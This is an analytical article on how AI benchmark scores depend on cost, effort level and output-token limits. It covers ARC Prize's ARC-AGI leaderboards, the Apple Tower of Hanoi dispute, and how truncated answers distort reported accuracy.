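ARC Prize's leaderboard plots each system's score on the vertical axis and its cost per task on the horizontal axis. Lines join the results for one model at different effort levels, and according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, these lines typically level off as thinking time increases. The most useful systems lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of systems for which no cheaper alternative scores as high. Several systems in the June 2025 results for ARC-AGI-1 are not on this frontier.

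| System | Score | Cost per task | Does a cheaper system score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview (low) | 75.7% | $200 | No |
| o3-pro (high) | 59.3% | $4.16 | Yes, o3 (high) |
| Claude Opus 4, 16,000-token thinking budget | 35.7% | $1.25 | Yes, Claude Sonnet 4 and others |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 33.0% | $0.569 | Yes, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others |
| o3 (high) | 60.8% | $0.50 | No |
| o4-mini (high) | 58.7% | $0.406 | No |
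| Claude Sonnet 4, 16,000-token thinking budget | 40% | $0.366 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 33.3% | $0.037 | No |
| Grok 3 Mini (low) | 16.5% | $0.0099 | No |

Some of the scores are too close to rank. The 1.5-point gap between o3 and o3-pro amounts to one or two of the 100 tasks, and a second run might reverse their order. Their costs differ by more than eightfold, which is much less likely to be due to chance. A list of scores alone would make the two models look nearly equal and leave out cost, the main practical difference between them.

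Cost per task excludes what a developer spends on training, which ARC Prize does not limit, so a small model trained specially for these puzzles can look extremely cheap. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports 29.5% on the public tasks at $0.0007 each, using a 150-million-parameter model trained on ARC-style puzzles. That cost is based on processor time at $3 an hour, whereas ARC Prize uses retail token prices, which include the provider's profit.

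Failed requests can also raise the cost per task. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver for ARC-AGI-2, the harder sequel, that cost $19.69 per task in its developers' run on public puzzles but $38.99 in ARC Prize's official run. The paper suggests that retries caused the difference. Even in the developers' own run, only 2,216 of 14,106 requests to GPT-5.2 succeeded, but they have no failure figures for the official run, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

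### Three prices for the same tokens

The $200-per-task figure for o3-preview is one of three that ARC Prize has used for the same run, all based on the same number of tokens. OpenAI had not set a price for the model, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price, and it changed its choice twice.

The original table listed a cost of $6,677 for the 6-sample run on the public tasks, a figure still available in Willison (2024), *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. Dividing that by the run's 111 million tokens gives about $60 per million tokens. At that rate, the semi-private run cost $2,010, or $20 per task. ARC Prize at first gave no cost for the larger runs, saying only that they used roughly 172 times the compute. Multiplying $2,010 by 172 gives about $346,000, or $3,460 per task. Pfister and Jud quote the same total for the 87.5% score.

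In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that Mike Knoop, an ARC Prize co-founder, thought o1-pro was a closer match to o3 because of the amount of test-time compute it used. The new rate was about ten times the old one, so Sherwood News reported that each puzzle might have cost up to $30,000, instead of the earlier estimate of $3,400.

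In December 2025 ARC Prize changed the rate again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro.

| Date | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,460 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26.80 | $4,560 |

The first two prices in this table and the March costs are calculated from the published totals. ARC Prize's table rounds $26.80 down to $26.

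Using the o1-pro rate was debatable because it may have counted parallel work twice. ARC Prize's token totals for o3-preview already include every sample, and part of o1-pro's high price may have covered parallel work that its own token count left out. Nobody could have been charged any of the three figures, because OpenAI never sold o3-preview.

The latest revision is also incomplete. Multiplying each token total by $80 per million reproduces only three of the four costs that ARC Prize now publishes.

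| Run | Tokens | Cost at $80 per million | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 6 samples | 33.5 million | $2,680 | $2,680 |
| Semi-private, 1,024 samples | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $456,000 |
| Public, 6 samples | 111 million | $8,880 | $66,772 |
| Public, 1,024 samples | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $760,000 |

The published cost of $66,772 for o3-preview's run on the public tasks is ten times the original $6,677. It corresponds to about $600 per million tokens, so it appears to be left over from the o1-pro revision. At $80 per million, the run cost about $22 per task, not the $167 in the table. o3-preview used fewer tokens per task on the public set (about 278,000) than on the semi-private set (about 335,000), but the published figures make a public task look six times as expensive.

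The assumed price also determines how many samples fit under a dollar limit. Running one sample on each of the 100 semi-private tasks took about 5.6 million tokens in total. A budget of $10,000 would pay for 29 samples per task at the original price, 22 at the current one, and only 2 at the price of o1-pro. At the o1-pro price, the 6-sample run that had taken first place under the limit would have cost $20,100, about twice the limit. ARC Prize still listed that run's score in June 2025, at $200 per task.

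### The released o3 and the answers that never came back

OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested this model, which was different from the o3-preview it had tested earlier. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, and did not offer customers as much test-time compute as o3-preview had used. It could also take images as input. Any of these changes might affect the score, so the difference between the two models' results can't be attributed to compute alone.

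The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the missing seven as wrong. The medium score would have been 57% if ARC Prize had counted only the tasks o3 answered, and 60% if o3 had solved all seven missing tasks.

At high effort, o3 and o4-mini did not return answers for most tasks. o3 answered 37 tasks and got 82% of them right, while the smaller o4-mini answered 29 and got 89% right. ARC Prize published these figures for transparency but gave neither model an official score at high effort.

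The 37 answers returned at high effort came disproportionately from the easier puzzles, so scoring only those answers would not be fair. ARC Prize found that answers returned earlier were more often correct and that wrong answers tended to use more tokens. The tasks that never returned an answer at high effort were also ones that models with less compute were less likely to solve.

The size of the bias depends on how many tasks are missing and how much harder they are. Let r be the share of tasks that returned an answer, a the accuracy on those tasks, and b the accuracy the model would have had on the rest.

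true score = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Reporting only *a*, the score on the fraction *r* of tasks with results, overstates the true score by (1 − *r*) × (*a* − *b*), where *b* is the score the model would have had on the missing tasks. If the missing tasks were equally hard, *a* and *b* would be equal and there would be no bias. With 63% of the tasks missing, even a moderate difference in difficulty has a large effect.

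Nobody knew b in April, but by June ARC Prize had published scores for both models at high effort, which give a rough check.

| | o3 (high) | o4-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks returned in April, out of 100 | 37 | 29 |
| Accuracy on the returned tasks | 82% | 89% |
| Score if every missing answer is wrong | 30% | 26% |
| Score if every missing answer is right | 93% | 97% |
| Score published in June | 60.8% | 58.7% |

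If o3 did equally well on the original 37 tasks the second time, it must have solved about 48% of the other 63. In that case, the April figure of 82% was about 21 points too high. Taken as a score, 82% would have put the released o3 above o3-preview's 75.7%, at a small fraction of the cost. It would also have put o4-mini ahead of o3, but o3 was slightly ahead in the June results.

Counting missing answers as wrong has the opposite fault, since it would have given o3 a score of 30% at high effort, below its score at low effort. ARC Prize's software waited for each complete answer over a single open connection, and in June ARC Prize reported that such requests had consistently timed out at higher effort levels. OpenAI had by then introduced a background mode for long requests. At least some of the missing answers were therefore lost because of how ARC Prize's software and OpenAI's service handled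 long waits, so they are weak evidence of whether the model could solve the puzzles. Such timeouts affect a score much as truncation at a token limit does.

On tasks that both medium and high effort solved, ARC Prize found that high effort consistently used more tokens to reach the same answers. The gap can be extreme in later models. Chollet and colleagues describe an ARC-AGI-1 task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000, over 1,400 times as many.

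### What a similar score costs now

The price of a good score on ARC-AGI-1 has fallen a long way since December 2024. Six months later, ARC Prize measured the released o3 at 60.8% for $0.50 per task, 15 points below o3-preview. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* gives costs for commercial models that score closer to o3-preview. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) gives them for two systems that use a language model to search for a rule and keep improving the best candidates. Jeremy Berman's system does this with written instructions and Eric Pang's with short programs.

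| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26.80 |
| Pang's program search | 77.1% | $2.56 (estimate) |
| Berman's instruction search, using Grok-4 | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 9 points higher than the 6-sample run at less than a hundredth of the cost. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the 1,024-sample run, which cost about 390 times as much. The survey also reports this multiple, which depends on the price borrowed for o3-preview. It would be about 300 with the original price and about 2,900 with o1-pro's price.

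*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* suggests that the 390-fold drop in cost probably reflects less parallel sampling, not better algorithms. Fewer samples would explain the lower cost, but not why GPT-5.2 Pro scored three points higher, since using fewer should lower a score if nothing else changes. The newer model must therefore have got more from each attempt.

Some of that improvement may be specific to the benchmark. ARC Prize (2025) believes that developers' models are overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, meaning that the models have learned from so many similar puzzles that the private ones are no longer really new to them. ARC Prize cannot tell whether this was deliberate. As evidence, it cites a test in which the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are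 the colours ARC uses. ARC Prize does not know how much this familiarity raises scores. Familiarity could also lower the cost per task, because a model that has already learned the common rules needs less reasoning to solve each puzzle.

By July 2026, extra effort had little room to improve scores on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% at both high and max effort, in runs that the $10,000 limit caps at an average of $100 per task.

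## The Tower of Hanoi dispute and answers cut off by output limits

ARC Prize did not receive most of o3's answers at high effort, so it could not tell how many of those puzzles the model would have solved. A public dispute about a similar problem began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. Critics replied that the models had reached their output limits before they could finish writing their answers.

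### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles because they could make each one gradually harder without changing its rules. They also distrusted the usual mathematics exams, because models had done worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 while people had done better, so the models may have seen the older questions in training.

- **Tower of Hanoi.** N discs of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves one disc at a time until the whole stack is on the third peg, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves.
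- **Checker Jumping.** N red and N blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping, which takes at least (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

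The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. They also tested o3-mini at medium and high effort, and a smaller model derived from R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens per response. The researchers analysed 25 responses per model for each puzzle size. A simulator carried out the listed moves in order, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

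On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models while using fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Above a size that depended on the puzzle and the model, every model scored close to zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven and eight discs.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning tokens, but they began to write fewer near the size at which their accuracy collapsed. The drop was sharpest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of these responses were well below the token limit, so Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a built-in limit on how far their reasoning could scale with difficulty.

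"The Illusion of Thinking" also tested models on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping with pseudocode for the solution in the prompt. The models only had to follow the pseudocode, but they failed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it.

### The output limit and the impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply dated 10 June 2025, argued that the test was at fault, mainly because long Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit in the models' output and some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

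The second objection was correct. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat in the larger puzzles, which cannot get six or more pairs across, but they marked the models wrong for failing to solve these cases. Lawsen adds that the models lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but he gives no examples of this.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards. The three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve, far too few for the output limit to matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake on it around the fourth move, although it solved five-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, almost every time. The researchers suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles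 because these are rare on the web.

The argument about output length went through two versions. The first assumed that a model writes out the complete list of moves so far at every step, because the prompt asked for complete lists during the reasoning. If each move takes 10 tokens and the solution has M moves, the total is

10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5 × M × (M + 1)

That gives about 20,000 tokens for six discs and 81,000 for seven. A 64,000-token limit would therefore run out between six and seven discs, close to where accuracy began to fall. But commenters pointed out that on large puzzles the models go straight to the final list of moves instead of writing this way, so Lawsen rewrote the section. He had also stated a figure of 5 tokens per move in his draft, but his formula used 10.

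### Which failures the limit can explain

If a model writes the list once, it needs about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens plus a little for formatting.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for one list | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 3 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
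| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |

With 13 or more discs, a model cannot give a correct answer in the required form, however well it reasons. The original experiment included such puzzles, but Shojaee and colleagues removed them from the revised version. At 12 discs, the list of moves leaves about 23,000 tokens for reasoning, so a model that wrote the list once while reasoning and again as its answer would run out of tokens.

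The limit can't explain the collapse at seven to nine discs, where most of the failures in the published results for individual models occur. At eight discs, the list of moves takes up about 4% of the allowance, and a model would have to use 251 tokens per move to fill it. The figure of 10 tokens per move comes from OpenAI's tokenizer. Other companies' tokenizers will differ somewhat, but nowhere near 25-fold.

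| Model | Result on Tower of Hanoi | Share of 64,000 tokens needed for the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | Solutions in its reasoning almost all wrong from 8 discs | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.2% at 8 discs | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Collapse at 9 discs | 8% |

The position of the first mistake supports the same conclusion. With 10 discs, the models typically went wrong within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. With 12 discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50, or roughly 500 tokens into a 41,000-token list.

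Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the output limit. He now argues that the models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. The evidence is a social media user's replication in which a model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. This could explain why the reasoning gets shorter on large puzzles, and a simulator that only checks for a complete solution would count such a response as a failure. Stopping early doesn't explain illegal moves near the start of the list, or the failures on 11-move river crossings. Shojaee and colleagues recorded what type of mistake ended each solution, but they don't say how many lists contained an illegal move and how many stopped before the puzzle was solved.

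A steady rate of small mistakes would also produce what looks like a sudden collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, so that its first mistake comes on average at move 100. Its chance of a perfect list is 53% with six discs, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. Real models don't fit this exactly, since Claude's first mistakes came earlier with 12 discs than with 10. But the calculation shows that a model's success rate could fall to near zero within two or three extra discs even if it understood the method perfectly.

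Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. It collapsed at eight discs instead of nine, so random choices were not the main cause. However, a model can also make systematic errors, which temperature zero does not remove.

### Shorter answers and solvable crossings

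Asking for a shorter answer is one way to test the output-limit argument. Lawsen asked several models for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which would itself take about 328,000 tokens to write out. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. He calls them the same models Apple tested, though only one of the four he lists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was in Apple's experiment. The task also differs from Apple's, which tested whether a model could carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake. Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, but the recursive program is a textbook example that models have probably seen many times, and the models Apple tested failed even when given the method.

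In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the moves themselves, but only a few at a time, so no single response had to be long. Each new request started from the position the previous moves had reached. The researchers ran 10 trials at each size from 3 to 10 discs, and the model still failed consistently from about eight discs.

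The model also used fewer tokens per request on the puzzles it could not solve. Every request asked for the same small number of moves, so this drop was probably not a way of avoiding a long answer. The researchers conclude that output limits explain only part of the failures in the original study. Results got worse when two copies of the model took turns, with difficulties starting at four discs. The pair mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

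*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the single-response version of Tower of Hanoi with a token limit less than half of Apple's. No response reached the 30,000-token limit. The paper concludes that the limit was not the main constraint, and that the models used fewer tokens than the first version of Lawsen's formula predicts.

The models did much better on River Crossing in the replication. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved them with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. These puzzles are easier than they sound because the same steps can be repeated: two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back. Each actor stays with their own agent throughout, and moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues had given this change in the puzzle's structure as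 their reason for leaving out the larger sizes.

The smaller puzzles are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble when the boat held two people. Apple used that boat size for three pairs, and the models it tested mostly failed. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. Apple's result for three pairs therefore doesn't extend to all reasoning models of the time.

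Most of the original finding about Tower of Hanoi still holds, at least for the models of 2025, because those models failed at sizes that fitted easily within their output limit. The objections do invalidate the results for more than 12 discs and for river crossings with six or more pairs.

### Separating finished from unfinished answers

Apple's critics had to work out from solution lengths whether the limit mattered, because they had no count of the responses that reached it. With that count, anyone can split a score into two parts. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, use this formula:

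accuracy = (1 − r) × accuracy when finished + r × accuracy when cut off

Here r is the truncation rate, the share of responses that hit the output limit. They applied the formula to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba that can answer with its thinking mode on or off. The benchmark was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and the output limit was 512 tokens.

With thinking on, the model finished 37.4% of its responses and got 99.0% of those right. Of the other 62.6%, it got 31.8% right.

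0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%

With thinking off, the same model scored 93.1% under the same limit and used 152 tokens on average instead of 460. The researchers call this loss the coupling tax because the reasoning and the answer share one limit, so a long chain of reasoning leaves no room for the answer. Thinking mode caught up only when they raised the limit to 2,048 tokens. It then used 744 tokens on average, nearly five times as many as with thinking off.

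The 99.0% accuracy in the formula comes from the questions that needed the least reasoning, so it is higher than the model would score on the whole set with no output limit. The 31.8% depends on how cut-off responses were marked. The software looked for a boxed answer, then for phrases that introduce a final answer, and finally took the last number in the text. If it had accepted only finished answers, the same responses would have scored 37.0% overall instead of 56.9%.

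The formula is true by definition, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge, so the match at 512 tokens is only a consistency check. They also used it to make predictions. From random samples of 50 GSM8K questions, they estimated accuracy at several limits with an average error of about 3.5 points. The same formula shows how many responses must finish before thinking is worthwhile. If the two accuracies stayed the same as the limit rose, thinking mode would reach 93.1% when

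share finished = (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8) = 91%

In practice, the accuracies change because the responses that finish later are to harder questions. For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers put the share at about 97%.

Larger models did worse under tight limits because they reasoned for longer. At 512 tokens in thinking mode, Qwen3.5-27B finished 0.7% of its responses and scored 18.4%, compared with 56.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. With thinking off, it scored 95.5%. At 4,096 tokens, it still scored lower with thinking (87.5%) than without it (98.0%). Thinking also lowered scores at larger limits on harder questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 54.8% with thinking and 68.4% without it at 2,048 tokens.

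### How often models reach the limit

The same output limit can cut off very different shares of responses. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K questions at temperature zero. With a 512-token limit, the model scored 92.0%, about 35 points higher than in *The Coupling Tax*. Most of the difference came from truncation, which affected 3.0% of responses, compared with 62.6% in *The Coupling Tax*. The higher score is close to the one in *The Coupling Tax* with thinking off, so the two papers probably used different modes or prompts.

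The same source shows how quickly a limit can stop mattering.

| Output limit in tokens | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

Below 512 tokens, doubling the limit raised the score by more than 40 points. Above that, another doubling added about one point. Someone who tested this model only at 256 tokens would conclude that it fails half of all grade-school problems.

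A limit of 2,048 tokens is severe for harder mathematics. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, MATH-500 and two other competition sets. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the model averaged a score of 62.4% and 6,132 tokens per response, so a limit of 2,048 would have cut off most responses.

Even a limit of 8,192 tokens was probably too low. The model's responses on AIME 2025 averaged 7,683 tokens, so many of them must have reached the limit. In the same table, two much larger open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Next-80B, average exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and score 0%. If every response hit a 2,048-token limit, we would expect these results, and the zeros would be almost no evidence of how well the models do mathematics.

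Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, limited each response to 32,768 tokens. The four reasoning models he tested averaged between 4,400 and 6,100 tokens on MATH-500 but between 14,500 and 18,000 on AIME. Individual responses vary widely around these averages, so the limit is much more likely to cut off a response on AIME.

Qwen3-8B solved about 83% of the AIME problems in this study in at least four of eight attempts. Zeng and colleagues measured the same model at 33.3% on AIME 2025 with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The problems and the scoring differ, but the lower token limit probably accounts for much of the gap.

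Althoubi recommends reporting the truncation rate for each benchmark separately, because a combined figure hides the benchmarks where the limit matters. Suppose a limit cuts off 0.5% of responses on the 500 MATH-500 problems and 10% on his 90 AIME problems. The combined rate would be 1.9%, low enough that a reader could miss the problem on AIME.

Some models' answers are still cut off at limits of 60,000 tokens or more. *Autodata* (2026) reports how often Qwen3.5-4B reached a limit of 65,536 tokens on its own validation questions and on the Principia benchmark. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) reports how often MiniCPM4.1-8B reached its limit at two strengths of steering, a technique that adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes. *GVS5H* (2026) gives cutoff rates for three models on coding tasks, with 500 runs each.

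| Model | Output limit in tokens | Responses that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, weaker steering | 63,488 | 4.9% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, stronger steering | 63,488 | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Principia | 65,536 | 17.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, validation questions | 65,536 | 23.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, coding | 128,000 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, coding | 250,000 | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, coding | 128,000 | 0% |

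A limit of 128,000 tokens made no difference to the two GPT-5.6 models but cut off almost a third of Qwen3.8-27B's runs on the same tasks. The same limit can therefore affect competing models very differently and change which one ranks higher.

Training can also change the truncation rate. One method in *Autodata* reduced Qwen3.5-4B's rate on the validation questions from 23.8% to 4.1%. Part of any gain in accuracy after such training comes from finishing more answers, which is useful but different from solving harder problems.

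### What to do with unfinished answers

The GSM8K responses at 512 tokens give a different score under each common way of handling truncation.

| Treatment of the cut-off responses | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them all as wrong | 37.0% |
| Look for an answer in the unfinished text | 56.9% |
| Leave them out | 99.0% |
| Raise the limit to 2,048 tokens and run again | about 93% |

The last figure is approximate because it is based on Nie and colleagues' statement that thinking mode caught up with the other mode at that limit.

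Benchmarks usually count unfinished answers as wrong, which understates what the model could do with a higher output limit. The score is still right for a user with the same limit, since that user would get no answer either.

Leaving out cut-off responses inflates measured accuracy, because truncation falls mostly on hard questions. In *Thinking Leakage*, questions with at least one cut-off response at the stronger steering averaged 29% accuracy at the weaker steering, compared with 69% for questions with none. The same bias arose when ARC Prize looked only at the o3 answers that had come back.

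Answers cut off by output limits can also change how models rank. In *GVS5H*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 66.8% at 128,000 tokens and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 70.4%. Qwen3.8-27B produced no code in 35 of its 500 runs. Excluding those runs raises its score to 71.8%, above Luna's, which stays the same because Luna produced code in every run.

Raising the limit is the most direct remedy, but it costs more and may recover few answers. *GVS5H* let Qwen3.8-27B write up to 250,000 tokens and used the same runs to work out what would have happened at 128,000. The higher limit raised the score from 66.8% to 70.0%, but 124 of the 150 runs that hit the lower limit also hit the higher one. Some responses may never end at any practical limit, because a model can get stuck repeating itself. A higher limit also changes how much compute the model can use, so the score can't be compared with those of models tested at the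 old limit.

Forcing an answer, as s1's budget forcing does when it ends the reasoning early, takes little extra compute and ensures that every response has an answer. But the score then includes lucky guesses and counts correct answers that an ordinary user would never see. *Settle* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to stop reasoning sooner and scored it with and without forced answers at a limit of about 16,000 tokens.

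| | Model's own finished answers | With forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 93.89% | 95.23% |
| Trained to stop sooner | 94.38% | 94.73% |

The trained model finishes within the limit more often and scores half a point higher when answers are not forced, but the original scores half a point higher when both models have to answer every question. The original also used more tokens, averaging 4,829 against 2,904 for the trained model. Forcing answers does not make up for a limit that is much too low. With a limit of 2,560 tokens, the original model scored 80.8% even with forced answers.

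Nie and colleagues propose separate token budgets for the reasoning and the answer. The model first tries the question with thinking off. If it doesn't finish, it gets a reasoning budget, and a separate call then reads the reasoning, complete or not, and writes the answer. On MATH-500, with 4,096 tokens for reasoning, this scored 74.0%, compared with 71.0% when reasoning and answer shared the limit. The researchers' margin of error for the 74.0% runs from 70.0% to 77.7%, which includes 71.0%, so the gain is uncertain. On GSM8K, their best version scored 91.4%, below the 93.1% that the model scored at 512 tokens with thinking off.

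Readers can use the truncation rate to work out how wrong a score could be. The true score lies between the score if every unfinished answer is counted as wrong and the score if every one is counted as right. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K at 512 tokens, that range is 37.0% to 99.6%, so readers can learn almost nothing about the model's ability from the test. For Qwen3.8-27B at 128,000 tokens, the range is 66.8% to 73.8% if only the runs without code count as unfinished. The model's score at the higher limit, 70.0%, falls inside that range.

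*Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends publishing the output limit, the truncation rate, the response lengths and the reason each response stopped. It also advises setting the limit separately for each model and task.

Shojaee and colleagues reported the output limit but not the share of responses it cut off. They also removed responses that weren't in the requested format, without saying how many, and these presumably included unfinished responses with no list of moves. If they had reported both numbers for each puzzle size, readers could have told how many of the 12-disc failures were caused by the limit.

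## GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 at four effort levels

An effort level can change how much a model writes on every task, even when no output limit cuts its answers short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 33.0% at low effort and 85.0% at xhigh on ARC-AGI-2, the harder sequel to the puzzles in the o3 test.

### Harder puzzles under the same rules

ARC-AGI-2 keeps ARC-AGI-1's coloured grids, hidden rules and two attempts per test input. ARC Prize (2025) launched it in March 2025 with evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. ARC Prize removed every old task that an entrant had solved in the 2020 competition, because those tasks were open to brute-force search, and wrote new ones around weaknesses it had seen in reasoning models. Some new tasks use symbols with meanings beyond their shape. Others have several interacting rules, or a rule that applies differently depending on context.

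OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort scored 35% on ARC-AGI-1 but 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize estimated that o3-preview with 6 samples per task would score about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, down from 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC Prize also tested the tasks on more than 400 members of the public. The average tester scored 60%, which is a fairer comparison for a single model than the often-quoted human score of 100%. The 100% figure means that at least two people solved each task, but ARC Prize selected the tasks to meet that condition, and Chollet and colleagues report that between 2 and 10 people attempted each one.

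AI systems have since caught up. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which had a tight compute limit, scored 24%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

### What each step up in effort bought

GPT-5.5 has five reasoning effort settings: none, low, medium, high and xhigh. The table below shows its verified ARC-AGI-2 results at the four settings that use reasoning, according to secondary reports. The last column is the gain in score divided by the increase in cost per task.

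| Effort level | Score | Cost per task | Points gained | Extra cost | Points per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.0% | $0.35 | | | |
| Medium | 70.4% | $0.86 | 37.4 | $0.51 | 73 |
| High | 83.3% | $1.45 | 12.9 | $0.59 | 22 |
| Xhigh | 85.0% | $1.87 | 1.7 | $0.42 | 4 |

Going from low to medium effort costs about $1.36 for each additional task solved. This rises to $4.57 from medium to high and nearly $25 from high to xhigh.

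Some of this decline is unavoidable, since a model that already solves 83% of the tasks has few left to gain. The percentage drop in failures at each step accounts for this. Failures fell by 56% from low to medium effort and by 44% from medium to high. From high to xhigh, they fell by only 10%, while the cost rose by 29%.

The results also don't follow the straight line on OpenAI's o1 chart, where the score rose by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. Measured against cost instead of compute, GPT-5.5 gained at a rate of 96 points per tenfold increase between low and medium effort, then 57 and 15 over the next two steps. Cost is an imperfect substitute because it includes the tokens of the puzzle itself, which don't increase with effort, so the amount of reasoning must have grown by a larger factor than the cost did.

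The gain from high to xhigh effort is two tasks out of 120. With one run per level, as is usual for ARC Prize, a difference this small could easily be chance. The gap between low and medium is far too large to be chance. GPT-5.5 scored well below the average human tester at low effort and above the average at medium.

Low effort is still the cheapest way to get a correct answer, at about $1.06 per task solved compared with $2.20 at xhigh. It might be the sensible setting for someone who has many similar tasks and can tell which answers are right. It fails two times out of three, though, so it is less suitable for someone who needs a particular task solved.

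### DeepSeek V4 Flash gains less from extra effort

ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) gives scores at three levels for a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Effort level | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| High | 87.0% | 56.0% |
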